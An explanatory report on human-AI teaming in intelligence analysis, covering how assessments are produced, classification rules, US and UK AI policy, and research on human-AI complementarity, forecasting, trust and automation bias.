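# Human-AI teaming in intelligence analysis: trust, autonomy and information sharing across organisations

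## How intelligence analysis works and what AI does in it

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into judgements that help presidents, ministers, military commanders and the officials around them make decisions. Most analysts are government employees. Their work resembles journalism or academic research, except that much of the evidence is secret and the people under study often try to hide or fake it. Agencies have long used software to sort that evidence. Artificial intelligence (AI) now also translates, labels and summarises it, and has begun to write some of the reports. Most of what governments have made public about this comes from the United States.

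### From a question to finished intelligence

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, separates puzzles from mysteries. More information can solve a puzzle, and someone can check the answer. A mystery depends on human behaviour, and the analyst may only be able to work out which events to watch for. Suppose the American president's national security adviser asks whether a country that has massed troops near a disputed border is going to invade. The location of the country's tank brigades is a puzzle, but its leader's decision next month is a mystery, and the leader may not know it yet either.

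The adviser's staff pass the question to an intelligence agency, where a manager gives it to an analyst who covers that country. The analyst checks what the agencies already hold and asks for more to fill any gaps. Several organisations then handle collection, the gathering of raw material. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and other agencies run the satellites and interpret the pictures. Open-source officers gather what anyone could read or buy, such as news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Little is public about the use of AI in recruiting human sources. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American outlet that publishes national security professionals, lists clandestine work among the hardest things to speed up.

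Processing makes the raw material readable, and AI has made a lot of progress in this step. Linguists used to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and imagery specialists used to watch drone video for hours. According to The Cipher Brief, an NSA language programme now identifies speakers and translates in more than 90 languages. Analysts use it for triage, which means sorting material by likely importance, so that they read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. Software from Project Maven, a US military programme, labels objects in images and video. Agencies use these tools because of the volume of material. Dstl estimates that reading everything now available would take millions of analysts. In the border case, processing produces a count of vehicles in a photograph and an English transcript of a call between two officers. Each goes out as a raw report, usually from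 a single source.

The analyst then searches the raw reports, decides which to believe and writes a draft. For open sources, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions). It summarises the material and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. Drafting is a newer use of AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. They will help draft key judgments (the main conclusions at the top of an assessment), edit for clarity and flag trends. Ellis was describing plans for the coming years, and he said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency already had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and one result was its first machine-written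 intelligence report.

The analyst then coordinates the draft by sending it to colleagues in other agencies who follow the same country, such as a military analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who counts brigades and someone at the State Department who reads the diplomatic traffic. They correct it, add evidence or record a dissent. Supervisors and editors then review the text against the tradecraft standards, the written rules for sourcing, reasoning and stating uncertainty. Ellis's coworkers are supposed to help by comparing drafts with the standards. For now, people do these steps, and they are slow. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, source checks and approval.

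Once reviewers have approved the assessment and the agency has sent it to its readers, it is called finished intelligence, unlike the raw reports it draws on. A briefer may take it to the White House in person, often as part of the President's Daily Brief. The adviser reads it and asks another question, and the work starts again. In Britain the final stage is more collective. The staff of the Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office, draft assessments, and senior people from the agencies and departments agree the text.

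AI has also started to appear in the delivery of intelligence, though the evidence is thin. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but does not name them or give numbers. If so, those products have skipped most of the coordination and review that make intelligence "finished". The same article describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system about a threat half an hour before a meeting and gets a validated assessment back. It argues that elements of this exist today, citing the 38-day American air campaign against Iran, in which AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets. The campaign shows speed, but it is weak support for the claim about assessments, because finding a target is a puzzle in Dstl's sense and the ambassador's question probably isn't.

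### Classification and compartments

Secrecy affects all these steps. American officials classify documents at one of three levels, based on the harm disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Staff hold clearances up to one of these levels. Britain's three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

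A security clearance is often not enough to see a piece of secret information, because besides its ordinary classification level the information may belong to a compartment, a category with its own access list. Agencies create compartments mainly to protect a particular source or collection method, and they keep some of the lists very short. Even a person on the list should see only what the job requires, under the need-to-know rule.

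In the border case, the satellite photographs might be Secret. The intercepted call might be Top Secret and belong to a compartment for that kind of interception, while a report from someone inside the foreign ministry belongs to another compartment. A State Department analyst whose comments the author needs may hold a Top Secret clearance and still not be allowed to read the most important paragraph. The finished assessment normally takes the highest marking of anything in it, so authors often prepare a second version for a wider readership that leaves out the sensitive details.

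Agencies' computers follow the same divisions, with separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and an AI system has to run on equipment approved for the data it handles. Analysts therefore can't use even a publicly available model on secret files until somebody has installed and approved it on a classified network. This is changing quickly. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

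### What makes a human-AI team

Officials and researchers often describe analysts and AI as a team, but the term is useful only if it distinguishes teamwork from tool use. In a human-AI team, people and AI systems work on a shared task and depend on each other's output. An analyst who runs a foreign newspaper article through a translation program is using a tool, because the analyst depends on the program's output but nothing the analyst concludes from it changes what the program does.

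In a version of what Ellis described, the analyst writes an outline and the AI drafts key judgments from it. The analyst rewrites two of them. The AI checks the new text against the standards and flags a claim that has no source, so the analyst goes back to the raw reports. The analyst and the AI are a team because each one's next piece of work depends on the other's last. Dstl also bases its account of "human machine teaming" on interdependence, and notes that the relationship often changes as the work goes on. The hope is that people and machines each do what they are good at, but some analysts told Dstl that working alongside certain AI systems was like baby-sitting "a narrow-minded genius".

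Triage is a borderline case. A system that ranks intercepts by fixed criteria, and hands the top of the list to an analyst, is a tool, however clever the ranking. Now suppose the system also records which intercepts the analyst opens, and ranks tomorrow's accordingly. The dependence then runs both ways, and by the definition this is a team, even if the analyst has no idea of being in one. (If engineers merely retrain the system on old records once a year, the link to the task at hand is too loose, and it is better to call that maintenance.)

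An agency can test the fixed ranking separately from the analysts who use it, by counting the important intercepts it misses. Testing the adaptive ranking this way would not show how it can reinforce an analyst's mistakes. For example, an analyst who expects no invasion skips the dull logistics calls, the system stops showing them, and the analyst takes their absence as evidence that nobody is moving fuel to the border.

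Being in a team is also separate from autonomy, meaning how much a system may decide or do without a person's approval. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of such agents within a decade. But an agent that works alone all night and delivers a complete report in the morning has a lot of autonomy and, by this definition, is hardly a teammate. Under the American rules, the people who use the systems answer for the analysis, even if the systems are called "coworkers".

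### The rules in force

Those rules come mainly from two documents. The older is Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI oversees the American intelligence agencies, and its directives bind all of them. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later amended it to comply with President Trump's orders ending federal diversity programmes.

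Under Directive 505, each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, enter its AI models in a shared registry and audit its systems periodically. Agencies may waive the minimum safeguards but must report each waiver within three days. Most important for analysts, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what it recommends. Most of the directive does not apply to free AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public. It therefore mostly does not cover an analyst who puts an unclassified question to a free chatbot, although the agencies' common risk framework still applies.

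The newer document is Memorandum 11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It covers the armed forces as well as the intelligence agencies, and its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. Agencies must make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and close the gap between what the public can use and what those staff can use. The memorandum also requires that systems be reliable and controllable, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It gives almost no guidance on how analysts should work with AI, apart from an order to set up a training curriculum. It left much of the detail to a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by early September. There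 is no public sign of the policy so far.

Memorandum 11 also "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on the same subject, together with "associated guidance". This complicates Directive 505, which relies on the Biden memorandum throughout. It takes its restrictions on certain uses of AI, its minimum safeguards and its impact assessments from that memorandum and a companion framework.

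The directive probably remains in force, although one could read "associated guidance" as revoking it too. Memorandum 11 does not name the directive or repeal the authorities under which Haines issued it: the National Security Act, an intelligence authorisation statute and a standing executive order on intelligence. The memorandum also tells agency heads to update their existing policies once the new guidance is out, which would be odd if those policies had already lapsed.

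ODNI's public list of directives is consistent with that reading but does not confirm it. ODNI's *Policies* page lists Directive 505 under a notice that the intelligence agencies' policies are "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction". The page is undated and the notice does not name the orders behind the review, so the review may or may not be a response to Memorandum 11. There is no known revision or withdrawal of the directive since the memorandum, though an unpublished one could exist. As of early December 2026, Directive 505 appears to be in force and under review. Its sections on risk refer to the Biden memorandum, which no longer exists, but its passage on personnel does not depend on that memorandum.

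ODNI may be preparing a successor. In March 2026 it was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*. ODNI has since changed directors. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the new director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the administration's AI task force.

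In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI", though some still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In newer federal documents, "superintelligence" may therefore refer to something like a translation program, although AI developers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

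Britain has no single counterpart to these two documents. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers military intelligence. The civilian agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, work under general law, chiefly the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and the use of bulk data whether a person or a machine reads the material. Dstl's guidance is not binding.

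## When an analyst and an AI do better together than apart

Whether working with an AI improves an analyst's assessment depends on whether the team is compared with the analyst or the AI. A human-AI team shows complementarity when it does better than either would alone. If the team does better than the analyst but worse than the AI, the AI has helped the analyst, but the agency would have had more right answers by using the AI alone.

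*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "human-AI synergy", meaning that the team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. It uses "human augmentation" when the team outperforms the human alone, whether or not it outperforms the AI. Many researchers look only for augmentation, which they can find without testing the AI by itself. Augmentation may be all an agency needs, since American staff must answer for analysis that draws on AI and the AI can't simply replace them. But comparing the team with the AI alone still matters, because it shows whether the analyst's corrections improve the AI's work or make it worse.

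### The arithmetic

Suppose an agency has an analyst and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about past events, such as whether an army moved fuel to a border in a given month. The agency later learns the correct answers. The AI gets 80 right and the analyst gets 70. Both are right on 58, so only the AI is right on 22, only the analyst on 12, and neither on 8.

The analyst then compares the two sets of answers and settles on one answer to each question. On 66 questions they agree, so nothing prompts a second look, although 8 of the agreed answers are wrong. The other 34 decide whether the team was worth having. By siding with the AI every time, the analyst scores 80. To do better, the analyst must pick the right side in more than 22 of the 34 (65%). Tossing a coin would get about 17 of them, for a total of 75, which is better than the analyst's 70 and still worse than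 the AI. Perfect choices would give 92, and no way of choosing between the two answers can give more. (If a question allows more than two answers, talking it over might produce one that neither side had at first, and then 92 is no longer the limit.)

The team can beat the AI without the analyst judging all 34 cases, which helps because 65% looks hard to reach for an analyst who was right in only 12 of them. Suppose the AI's answer stands unless the analyst feels fairly sure that it is wrong. The team gains a point each time the analyst is right to overrule the AI and loses one each time the analyst is wrong to, so it beats the AI if more than half of these decisions are right. An analyst who overrules the AI five times, and is right four times, raises the team's score by three points, to 83.

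Accuracy scores alone can't show an agency how much a team could gain, because the gain also depends on how many questions the analyst and the AI both get right. Suppose the analyst answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the AI answers 80. If the AI's 80 included all of the analyst's 70, a team that always chose the better answer would still score only 80. If they shared only 50 right answers, the smallest overlap possible, the same team would score 100.

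### Why a team need not outdo its members

Hopes for human-AI teams often rest on an argument like this:

1. People and AI have different strengths, so they make different mistakes.
2. Where their mistakes differ, one of them has the right answer.
3. When they disagree, the team can tell who is right.
4. Working together does not spoil what each of them contributes.
5. So the team does better than either member.

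In their review of the field, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) conclude more cautiously that humans and AI with complementary abilities can do better together than either can alone, and they warn that the interactions are complex. The stronger claim, that such a group must do better, follows only if every premise holds.

The mistakes people and AI make are only partly different. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's errors with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that the errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. The overlap is probably greater in intelligence work, because the analyst and the AI often read the same reports, so a false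 story planted by a foreign ministry can fool both.

Byun and Wilder also worked out how shared errors affect a forecaster who does not know how good the AI is. In their basic model, the forecaster can be sure of gaining from the AI only if γ < δ × v. Here γ is the most that the two sides' errors might vary together, δ is the least that the AI's forecasts might vary with the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is noise. If γ is zero or negative, any AI with some minimum of skill is enough. As γ grows, the AI has to be better or the forecaster's predictions noisier. This is the condition for doing better than the forecaster alone, so shared errors can make it uncertain whether the AI helps at all.

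The argument is weakest where it assumes that the team can tell who is right. When the analyst and the AI have different strengths, at least one of them is more likely to find the right answer, but the team still has to recognise it. The analyst may be able to check the answer to a puzzle, but on a mystery needs some other reason to accept or reject the AI's judgement. Calibrated trust, which matches the AI's reliability on the task at hand, would provide one.

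People working with an AI can also become more accurate overall but less useful as a check on its errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer from three raters for each question. Raters without help correctly answered 36.2% of the questions that Google's Gemini model had got wrong. When Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers for the raters to edit, that figure fell to 21.8%, even though their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues report this as an observed difference and do not treat it as proof that the help caused it.

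Some evidence points the other way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports no sign that errors common to AI models have spread to forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. However, the study was not randomised, and the forecasters did not have an AI's answer already filled in on the form.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review is the usual starting point. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly covers older systems that classify or predict. Results are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but scored 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI alone, so they did not show complementarity.

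The average combines two opposite results. The team beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which an AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The reviewers guess that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. They have not tested this, but it fits the results, because choosing well between two answers takes some of the same knowledge as producing one.

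Human-AI teams did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. On the creation tasks, the average gain over the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, was 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could be zero. The difference matters for analysts because they do both kinds of task when they decide whether a report is credible and write the assessment.

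Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, released an update covering 420 papers, nearly all new. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task came closer to complementarity, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The complementarity figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters still don't test the AI alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind current ones.

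Some human-AI teams do better than either the people or the AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, which is close to the part of analysis in which someone weighs sources against a claim. The study used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and the share of ratings that agreed was used to measure its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of paid raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving the raters just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When they also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

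That design used a rule to send people the questions on which they were likely to do better than the AI, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it. The whole gain came from about a seventh of the sentences. The result is a little overstated, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off for how well it did on these same sentences, and some of the raters who saw the evidence may already have practised in earlier rounds. Practice clearly mattered, since in a later round raters working alone had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them do worse, but sorting by confidence still helped, reaching 90.3%.

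Shi and colleagues tried similar sorting rules on their harder questions and found almost no improvement. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source. People and AI made different mistakes on these questions, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which was right.

The arithmetic from the invented example also applies to their data, with Anthropic's Sonnet model as the AI, and to a test in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). In that test, specially trained models and a panel of 48 senior experts judged 89 pitches for management research. Split questions are those where exactly one side is right. The last column gives the share of them that the team must get right to beat the AI.

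| | Both right | Only AI right | Only people right | Neither right | Ceiling | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 58% | 22% | 12% | 8% | 92% | over 65% |
| Shi and colleagues | 49.8% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 78.0% | over 55% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | 27.0% | 36.0% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 77.5% | over 71% |

In both real cases, a team that always chose correctly would score more than 12 points above the AI alone. On the safety questions, the team would need to choose only slightly better than chance to beat the AI, but the rules that Shi and colleagues tested mostly failed to do so.

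The benefit of working together is clearer in stock management. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who placed orders with advice from a language model and a standard ordering formula did about 10% better than people with only the formula or the model with only the formula, whichever did better. Most judgements about foreign governments, though, take longer to show results than stock orders do.

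### Forecasting

Forecasting comes closest to the mysteries that analysts work on, and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. AI fairly clearly helps individual forecasters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which people forecast better with an AI assistant, even when its instructions made it overconfident. It is much harder for a person and an AI together to forecast better than the AI alone.

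Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot in which 77 adults in Berkeley, California, worked in groups of three on questions about economics, business and international relations from the betting site Polymarket. Each person entered a forecast, which was scored as the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7. The four AI models alone averaged 5.5, and the best two scored 4.6.

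The 42 people with AI varied enormously. Ming sorted them afterwards by how they had worked:

- 24 mostly adopted the AI's answer and scored 10.4.
- 9 used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time.
- 9 went back and forth with it, questioning and adding to its reasoning, and scored 3.8.

Taken together, they averaged about 13.6, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone. Ming emphasises the nine who beat every model, and notes that they scored high on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. But they are only nine people, picked out after the results were known, and people in the same group of three are hardly independent cases. Ming also says they matched or beat the market, but the market's score of 3.5 was slightly better than theirs.

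An agency could instead set the procedure in advance. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests one in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied this to six existing datasets, including two with a combined 474 questions on geopolitical forecasting. On all six, the procedure beat a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it never beat the AI alone.

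In the invented example, a second analyst who is also right 70% of the time, and who makes mistakes independently of the first, would settle about 24 of the 34 disagreements correctly and bring the team to nearly 82 correct answers. But analysts with the same training tend to miss the same things. If the second analyst is still right 70% of the time overall but correctly answers only half of the questions the first one missed, the team gets about 78 right. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's.

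Larger crowds may have more to add. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that combining an AI system's forecasts with the prediction-market consensus beat the consensus alone. A market pools the judgments of many people with money at stake, which makes it a much stronger partner than one analyst.

### Studies with analysts themselves

None of these experiments used intelligence analysts, and the public research on analysts or their tasks does not measure performance. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a test tool built at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. The user gets a scenario, such as an unknown drone near a military site, and has to find out whether it means an attack, espionage or a false alarm. In manual mode the user does all the work. In autonomous mode software agents collect and process the information alone, and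 in collaborative mode the user and the agents do it together.

This set-up is almost exactly what a test of complementarity needs, since it would yield scores for the person, the AI and the team on the same cases. But the agents were simulated, and van Diggelen and colleagues report no participants or results. They argue for the collaborative mode because a user of the autonomous mode can't correct the agents' mistakes, keep them away from sensitive sources or use experience to steer them. These are good reasons to involve a person, whether or not doing so improves accuracy. The planned evaluation does not seem to be public.

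Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) recruited six professional analysts from Britain and the United States for *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*. Their tool, CISpaces, predates the current language models. An analyst lays out claims and evidence as a diagram, and the software identifies which claims are compatible and can together form a hypothesis. It also records where each piece of information came from. The six analysts watched a ten-minute video of the tool rather than using it themselves, then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions.

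Most of the six experts' answers were favourable. They thought CISpaces would make analysis more robust and easier for colleagues to follow, but were less sure how it would affect the time needed. One said that building the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold". Another pointed out that a single piece of information can arrive by several routes and be mistaken for several pieces. An AI reading the same reports could easily make the same mistake. Toniolo and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the tool's methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis", but their questionnaire about a video can't show this because it measured only whether the experts liked the idea.

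The best evidence on whether analysts do better with an AI comes from studies of paid raters and volunteer forecasters. Analysts know their subjects better than those people do, which should help them choose between answers. They also work with secret and sometimes deliberately false material, and it is hard to say whether that would improve or worsen the result. Agencies may have run better tests in secret.

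### Whether stronger models leave less for analysts to add

As the AI improves, teaming it with an analyst may add less to what the AI achieves alone. Suppose the AI in the invented example improves from 80 right answers out of 100 to 95, while the analyst stays at 70 and only chance governs which questions both get right. The analyst now has the right answer to three or four of the AI's five misses, but is wrong in 28 or 29 other disagreements. To match the AI alone, the team must resolve about 89% of disagreements correctly, up from 65%, and it can gain at most three or four points. The analyst still benefits from a better AI, perhaps more than before.

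AI systems seem to be catching up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap well within chance. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts several models level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores there date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because the professionals there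 were competing in summer 2026.

The other answer is that people will keep adding something because their mistakes differ from the AI's. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals each still beat every AI system. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors resembled a model's less than another model's errors did, so choosing perfectly between a person's answer and a model's would score 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for choosing between two models' answers. But they kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, and dropped others because the models were nearly perfect on them. Their result shows that people can add something where AI is still weak, and the number of such tasks may be shrinking.

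A better reason to expect analysts to keep contributing is that they know things that are not in the files. An analyst who once served in a foreign capital may remember that a particular general always moves fuel in March. A model would not learn this by reasoning better, though it would if somebody wrote it down. Agencies may also respond to better AI by asking harder questions, which would bring the AI's score back down and give analysts more to correct.

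When an analyst and an AI read the same material, analysts who review everything the AI produces may well do more harm than good. They would do better to concentrate on cases where the AI's confidence is low or where they have information the AI lacks. How much that information helps is still a guess. To measure it, an agency would have to give analysts information withheld from the AI, then score the analysts alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same questions.

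## Trust: when analysts should rely on an AI and when they do

Analysts would gain little from an AI if they rechecked everything it gave them, so they accept some of its output unchecked. How much they accept depends partly on how far they trust it. Many researchers use the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if the agent fails. An analyst is in this position when she bases an assessment on an AI's summary of forty reports she hasn't read. Her assessment will be wrong if the summary left out the one that mattered.

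### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, whether or not one trusts it. People mostly rely on what they trust, but not always. Suppose an analyst has 300 intercepted messages in a language she can't read and a briefing in two hours. She distrusts the only translation program on her network because it confused two towns last month, but no linguist is free, so she relies on it anyway. Her colleague trusts the public chatbot he uses at home, but he can't rely on it at work because he isn't allowed to put secret files into it.

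Trustworthiness is how much the system itself deserves trust on a given task, and the example doesn't show how trustworthy the program is. The two towns may have been its only mistake in a thousand messages, in which case the analyst's distrust is misplaced. Or the program may be poor, and she is right to distrust it, but poor translations are still going into the briefing.

An agency can easily mistake its analysts' use of an AI tool for trust in it. Usage logs would not distinguish an analyst who trusts the tool from one who uses it only because of a deadline. Questionnaires can mislead too. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the American National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals reported relying more on an AI when its recommendations came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase.

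When people have a choice, distrust tends to affect which tools they use. They work around or refuse a tool they distrust, however well it performs, according to MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023). Lee and See call this "disuse", and use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an analyst might use a machine translation to choose which messages a linguist should read, but never quote from it.

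### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task. Suppose an AI correctly answers 90% of familiar questions, such as those about an army that the agency has watched for decades, but only 50% of unfamiliar ones. An analyst correctly answers 70% of each kind, and three quarters of the questions are familiar. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she scores 80% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%). If she never accepts it, she scores 70%. If she accepts it on familiar questions and uses her own judgement on the rest, she scores 85%.

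The analyst beats the AI here without judging whether a particular answer is right, because she only has to recognise the kind of question. If she recognises each kind equally well, she needs to sort more than 75% of the questions correctly to do better than she would by always accepting the AI's answers.

Analysts need to know more than an AI's average accuracy to decide when to rely on it. An analyst who hears that the system is "80% accurate", and so accepts four in five of its answers regardless of the type of question, scores 78%. Her level of trust matches the system's overall record, but she would have scored 80% by accepting every answer.

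The mix of questions can also change. In a crisis, events may be unlike anything in the files, so that only a quarter of the questions are familiar:

| | Quiet period (75% familiar) | Crisis (25% familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 80% | 60% |
| Never accepts it | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts it on familiar questions only | 85% | 75% |

An analyst who learned in quiet years that it works well to accept all of the AI's output would do worse in the crisis than she would with no AI, even though the AI has not changed and her past experience of it was accurate.

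### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine misses (an error of omission). In the border case, an analyst makes an error of commission if she repeats the software's count of 40 tanks when the photograph plainly shows decoys. She makes an error of omission if she never looks for fuel convoys because the software flagged none.

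Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 as a military example of automation bias. American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the automated tracking and identification systems failed and the crews' established practice was to follow the automated settings. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

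People seem especially quick to give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake. *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, a review by Dreslin and Baweja from an American national laboratory, describes experiments from 2015 with more than 2,000 participants. The human adviser's error was 15% to 29% larger than the algorithm's on one forecasting task, and 90% to 97% larger on another. Participants preferred the human even after seeing that the algorithm did better.

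A single error is usually weak evidence that an AI is unreliable. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten answers, so an analyst who drops each tool at its first mistake will soon drop nearly all of them, including the good ones. If she has already checked 50 answers and found 45 right, one more error lowers the measured accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Some errors deserve more weight. Citing a report that doesn't exist matters far more than translating an adverb clumsily, because it means the AI's other citations need checking.

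A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So as an AI improves, analysts may let a larger share of its mistakes through to the reader, although the total can still fall because the AI makes fewer.

Feedback can correct both too little trust and too much. Dreslin and Baweja describe a study in which 30 people sorted good drinking glasses from faulty ones with an automatic quality monitor. The participants' trust started below the monitor's accuracy and moved towards it with use, although they accepted some advice they should have rejected. Analysts rarely get feedback like that. A wrong translation may be discovered within the hour, but a wrong judgement about a foreign leader's intentions may not be discovered for a year, and sometimes never is.

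### What intelligence professionals describe

The best public evidence on trust in real intelligence work comes from interviews by two researchers at Sonalysts, an American defence contractor. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked 29 people with careers across the American military and intelligence agencies to recall an occasion when they gained or lost trust in an AI system. They used the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks for one defining event instead of general opinions. They collected 30 incidents and coded each for the factors involved. The most common factors were whether people could understand the system and how well it performed, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

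Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, an early report on nine of the naval stories, covers four of trust gained and five of trust lost. Lack of understanding featured in all five losses. Usefulness for the job mattered in six of the nine stories. Errors and false alarms appeared in three of the losses, but nobody cited their absence as a reason for gaining trust. A colleague's endorsement contributed to two of the gains and none of the losses. Predictability, which theorists usually list among the main factors, didn't come up. One participant remarked that submarine warfare involves ambiguous information anyway.

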